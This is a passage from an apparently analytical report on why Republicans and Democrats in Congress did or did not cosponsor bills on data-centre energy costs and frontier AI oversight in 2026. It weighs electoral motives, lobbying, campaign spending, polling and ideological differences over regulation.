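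Senate Democrats blocked the Ratepayer Protection Act in September, which fits this account because passing it would have given Jon Husted a win shortly before the election. *Senate Democrats Block Data Center Bill* (Goddard, 2026) quotes Punchbowl News, which called data centres the defining issue of Husted's race and reported that Democrats denied any political motive.

But the campaign didn't stop all cooperation. Seven Democrats signed on to the Ratepayer Protection Act, including Kathy Castor, who helped lead it. Van Hollen was also seeking a Republican partner in the month that Bloomberg Government described the campaign, so at least one Democrat was willing to share credit with a Republican.

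Voters blame utilities as well as data centres for high energy bills. Among people whose home energy costs had risen, 64% named utilities' desire to make more money as a major reason, according to Pew Research Center's *Many Americans hold utility companies responsible for their rising home energy bills* (2026). *64% of Americans blame utilities for surging power prices* (Marshall, 2026) reported that both parties' voters put much of the blame on utilities. A campaign against data centres still suited Democrats, because it tied high energy bills to technology companies close to Trump.

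Republicans who wanted to act on data-centre costs could support the president's Ratepayer Protection Pledge instead of a bill. In a poll by the Rainey Center, a think tank, 65% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats backed the pledge. The question named Trump and described the pledge as "requiring" companies to generate their own electricity. The pledge is voluntary, so some respondents may have thought they were supporting a law.

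There was no comparable alternative on frontier oversight until the Accord of 29 September 2026. By then, Republicans had already signed on to three of the four frontier bills in the count. The fourth, Schiff's MONITOR Act, came later, and no Republican has signed on to it. This fits the idea that a presidential pledge makes Republicans less likely to join a bill, though one bill is very little evidence.

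The pledge is a weaker explanation for the lack of Republican support for Van Hollen's bill. He introduced the bill on 15 January, almost seven weeks before companies signed the pledge, and was still looking for a Republican sponsor in late February, when Trump had only just announced the deals. The pledge may also have encouraged some Republicans to legislate and seems to have steered them towards a bill that resembled it, since 37 of them sponsored the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would write part of the pledge into law.

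A Republican could agree that data-centre companies should cover their own costs and still refuse to cosponsor Van Hollen's bill, because it would also give priority to data centres that bring low-carbon power and meet labour standards. Most Republicans want the country to prioritise fossil fuels, while an overwhelming majority of Democrats prefer wind and solar power, according to Pew Research Center (2026).

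These conditions can't explain much of the wider pattern. Heinrich's bill has no labour conditions, and neither his bill nor Schiff's ranks data centres by carbon emissions, yet neither has a known Republican supporter. This is weak evidence, because neither bill had a Democratic cosponsor at last count either. The GRID Act also has a labour condition, yet its lead sponsor is a Republican.

The Republican approach to data centres is mainly to remove obstacles. E&E News said Tom Cotton's DATA Act might appeal more to Republican leaders than the GRID Act, because it loosens federal rules to encourage off-grid power, while the GRID Act would require it. Cotton's bill has no known Democratic sponsor, and most of the Democrats' mandates have no Republican sponsors. The split looks like an ordinary disagreement about how much the government should regulate.

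The parties have that disagreement over frontier AI too, but there they found a compromise. The FRONTIER Act imposes federal duties on developers, which Democrats want, and limits state law, which Republicans want. No data-centre bill offers a similar exchange. A bill that made data centres pay for upgrades and also sped up permits for energy projects, which the technology industry badly wants, might give both parties a reason to sponsor it.

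### Does outside pressure bring the parties together?

The Data Center Coalition, whose members include Amazon and Google, spent almost $1 million lobbying in Washington in 2025, according to OpenSecrets figures in E&E News. Its members also lobby separately, so the industry's total is much higher. Blumenthal, who said "Big Tech has a lot of sway around here," expected companies to support the GRID Act's aims in public and work against the bill in private.

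This could help explain why binding bills attract fewer partners, but spending totals don't show whether a member refused to sign because of lobbying. Blumenthal also has an interest in blaming lobbyists for his bill's slow progress. Industry lobbying does not always succeed, either. The coalition could not stop a House committee from narrowing the Ratepayer Protection Act to data centres.

Companies and safety groups also fund election campaigns. Leading the Future, a group of political committees that favours light federal regulation, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from donors including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. Both groups back candidates from both parties.

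Spending on both parties by both sides of the AI debate might help keep party lines loose, because members of either party can find donors whichever side they take. It could equally be a result of loose party lines, since donors have little reason to back both parties once one has clearly taken their side. The spending alone doesn't show which came first.

In *Democrats Have A Mandate. They Can’t Repeat Congress’s Tech Governance Failures*, Haven (2026) argues that technology companies' money and access have long swayed both parties, and predicts that companies will court Democrats now that the party has won Congress. Haven runs Data & Society, a research group that wants stronger regulation.

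Safety groups sometimes oppose bipartisan bills. Americans for Responsible Innovation opposed the draft that Trahan released with Jay Obernolte. The two then narrowed its limits on state law and kept working together, so outside pressure may have changed the bill's text more than its list of sponsors.

Unions have mixed interests in data centres. Electricians and builders get work from their construction and would lose jobs under a moratorium. Office workers' unions have more reason to fear the AI that the finished data centres will run. Adding a labour condition to a cost bill can win union support, but it may also put off Republicans. Hawley is willing to include one, but that is unusual in his party, so we can infer little from it about other Republicans.

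### Do the votes match what sponsors say?

Sponsors mostly say they are responding to voters. Hawley told E&E News that voters wanted protection from higher bills and would make things "unpleasant" for politicians who ignored them. After the midterms, Trahan (2026) argued in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* that the public had backed guardrails on AI.

The election is weaker evidence for this than Trahan suggests. Hashim (2026) concluded in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI did not seem to decide most people's votes, except in some local races and ballot measures. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democrats' victories partly to anxiety about AI and technology. The clearest result was that voters passed more than 30 ballot measures to restrict data centres.

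Sponsors' claims can be only partly checked against votes in Congress, because neither chamber has held a recorded floor vote on a binding data-centre cost bill. Republicans told Van Hollen that they more or less supported making data centres pay, and all 53 Republican senators then voted to take up a bill that would only require states to consider doing so. That vote shows they could accept a weak rule, but not whether they would accept a binding one.

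Almost no Republicans have signed the binding bills. They may object to the mandates, or they may not want to help Democrats with a campaign issue. Senate Democrats' votes against the Ratepayer Protection Act are just as hard to interpret, because in both cases principle and electoral advantage favoured the same choice.

### What would separate these explanations?

The next Congress will provide a better test. Democrats plan to introduce many bills on AI and data centres once they take control, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). That would lower the share of bills with bipartisan sponsorship even if no Republican changed their mind, so which Republicans sign on to which bills will be more informative than the overall percentage.

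If the 2026 campaign was the main obstacle, some Republicans will probably cosponsor binding cost bills in early 2027, when the next federal elections are almost two years away. If they object to mandates, they will keep cosponsoring bills like the Ratepayer Protection Act and avoid bills like Schiff's. A bill that paired mandatory payments with faster permits would show whether they would accept mandates as part of a trade.

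Future jobs bills will make it easier to judge how important Hawley and Warner are to this cooperation. It will have spread beyond them if new pairs of members introduce such bills together, but if the same few senators remain the sponsors, the bipartisan record on AI will still depend heavily on that small group.
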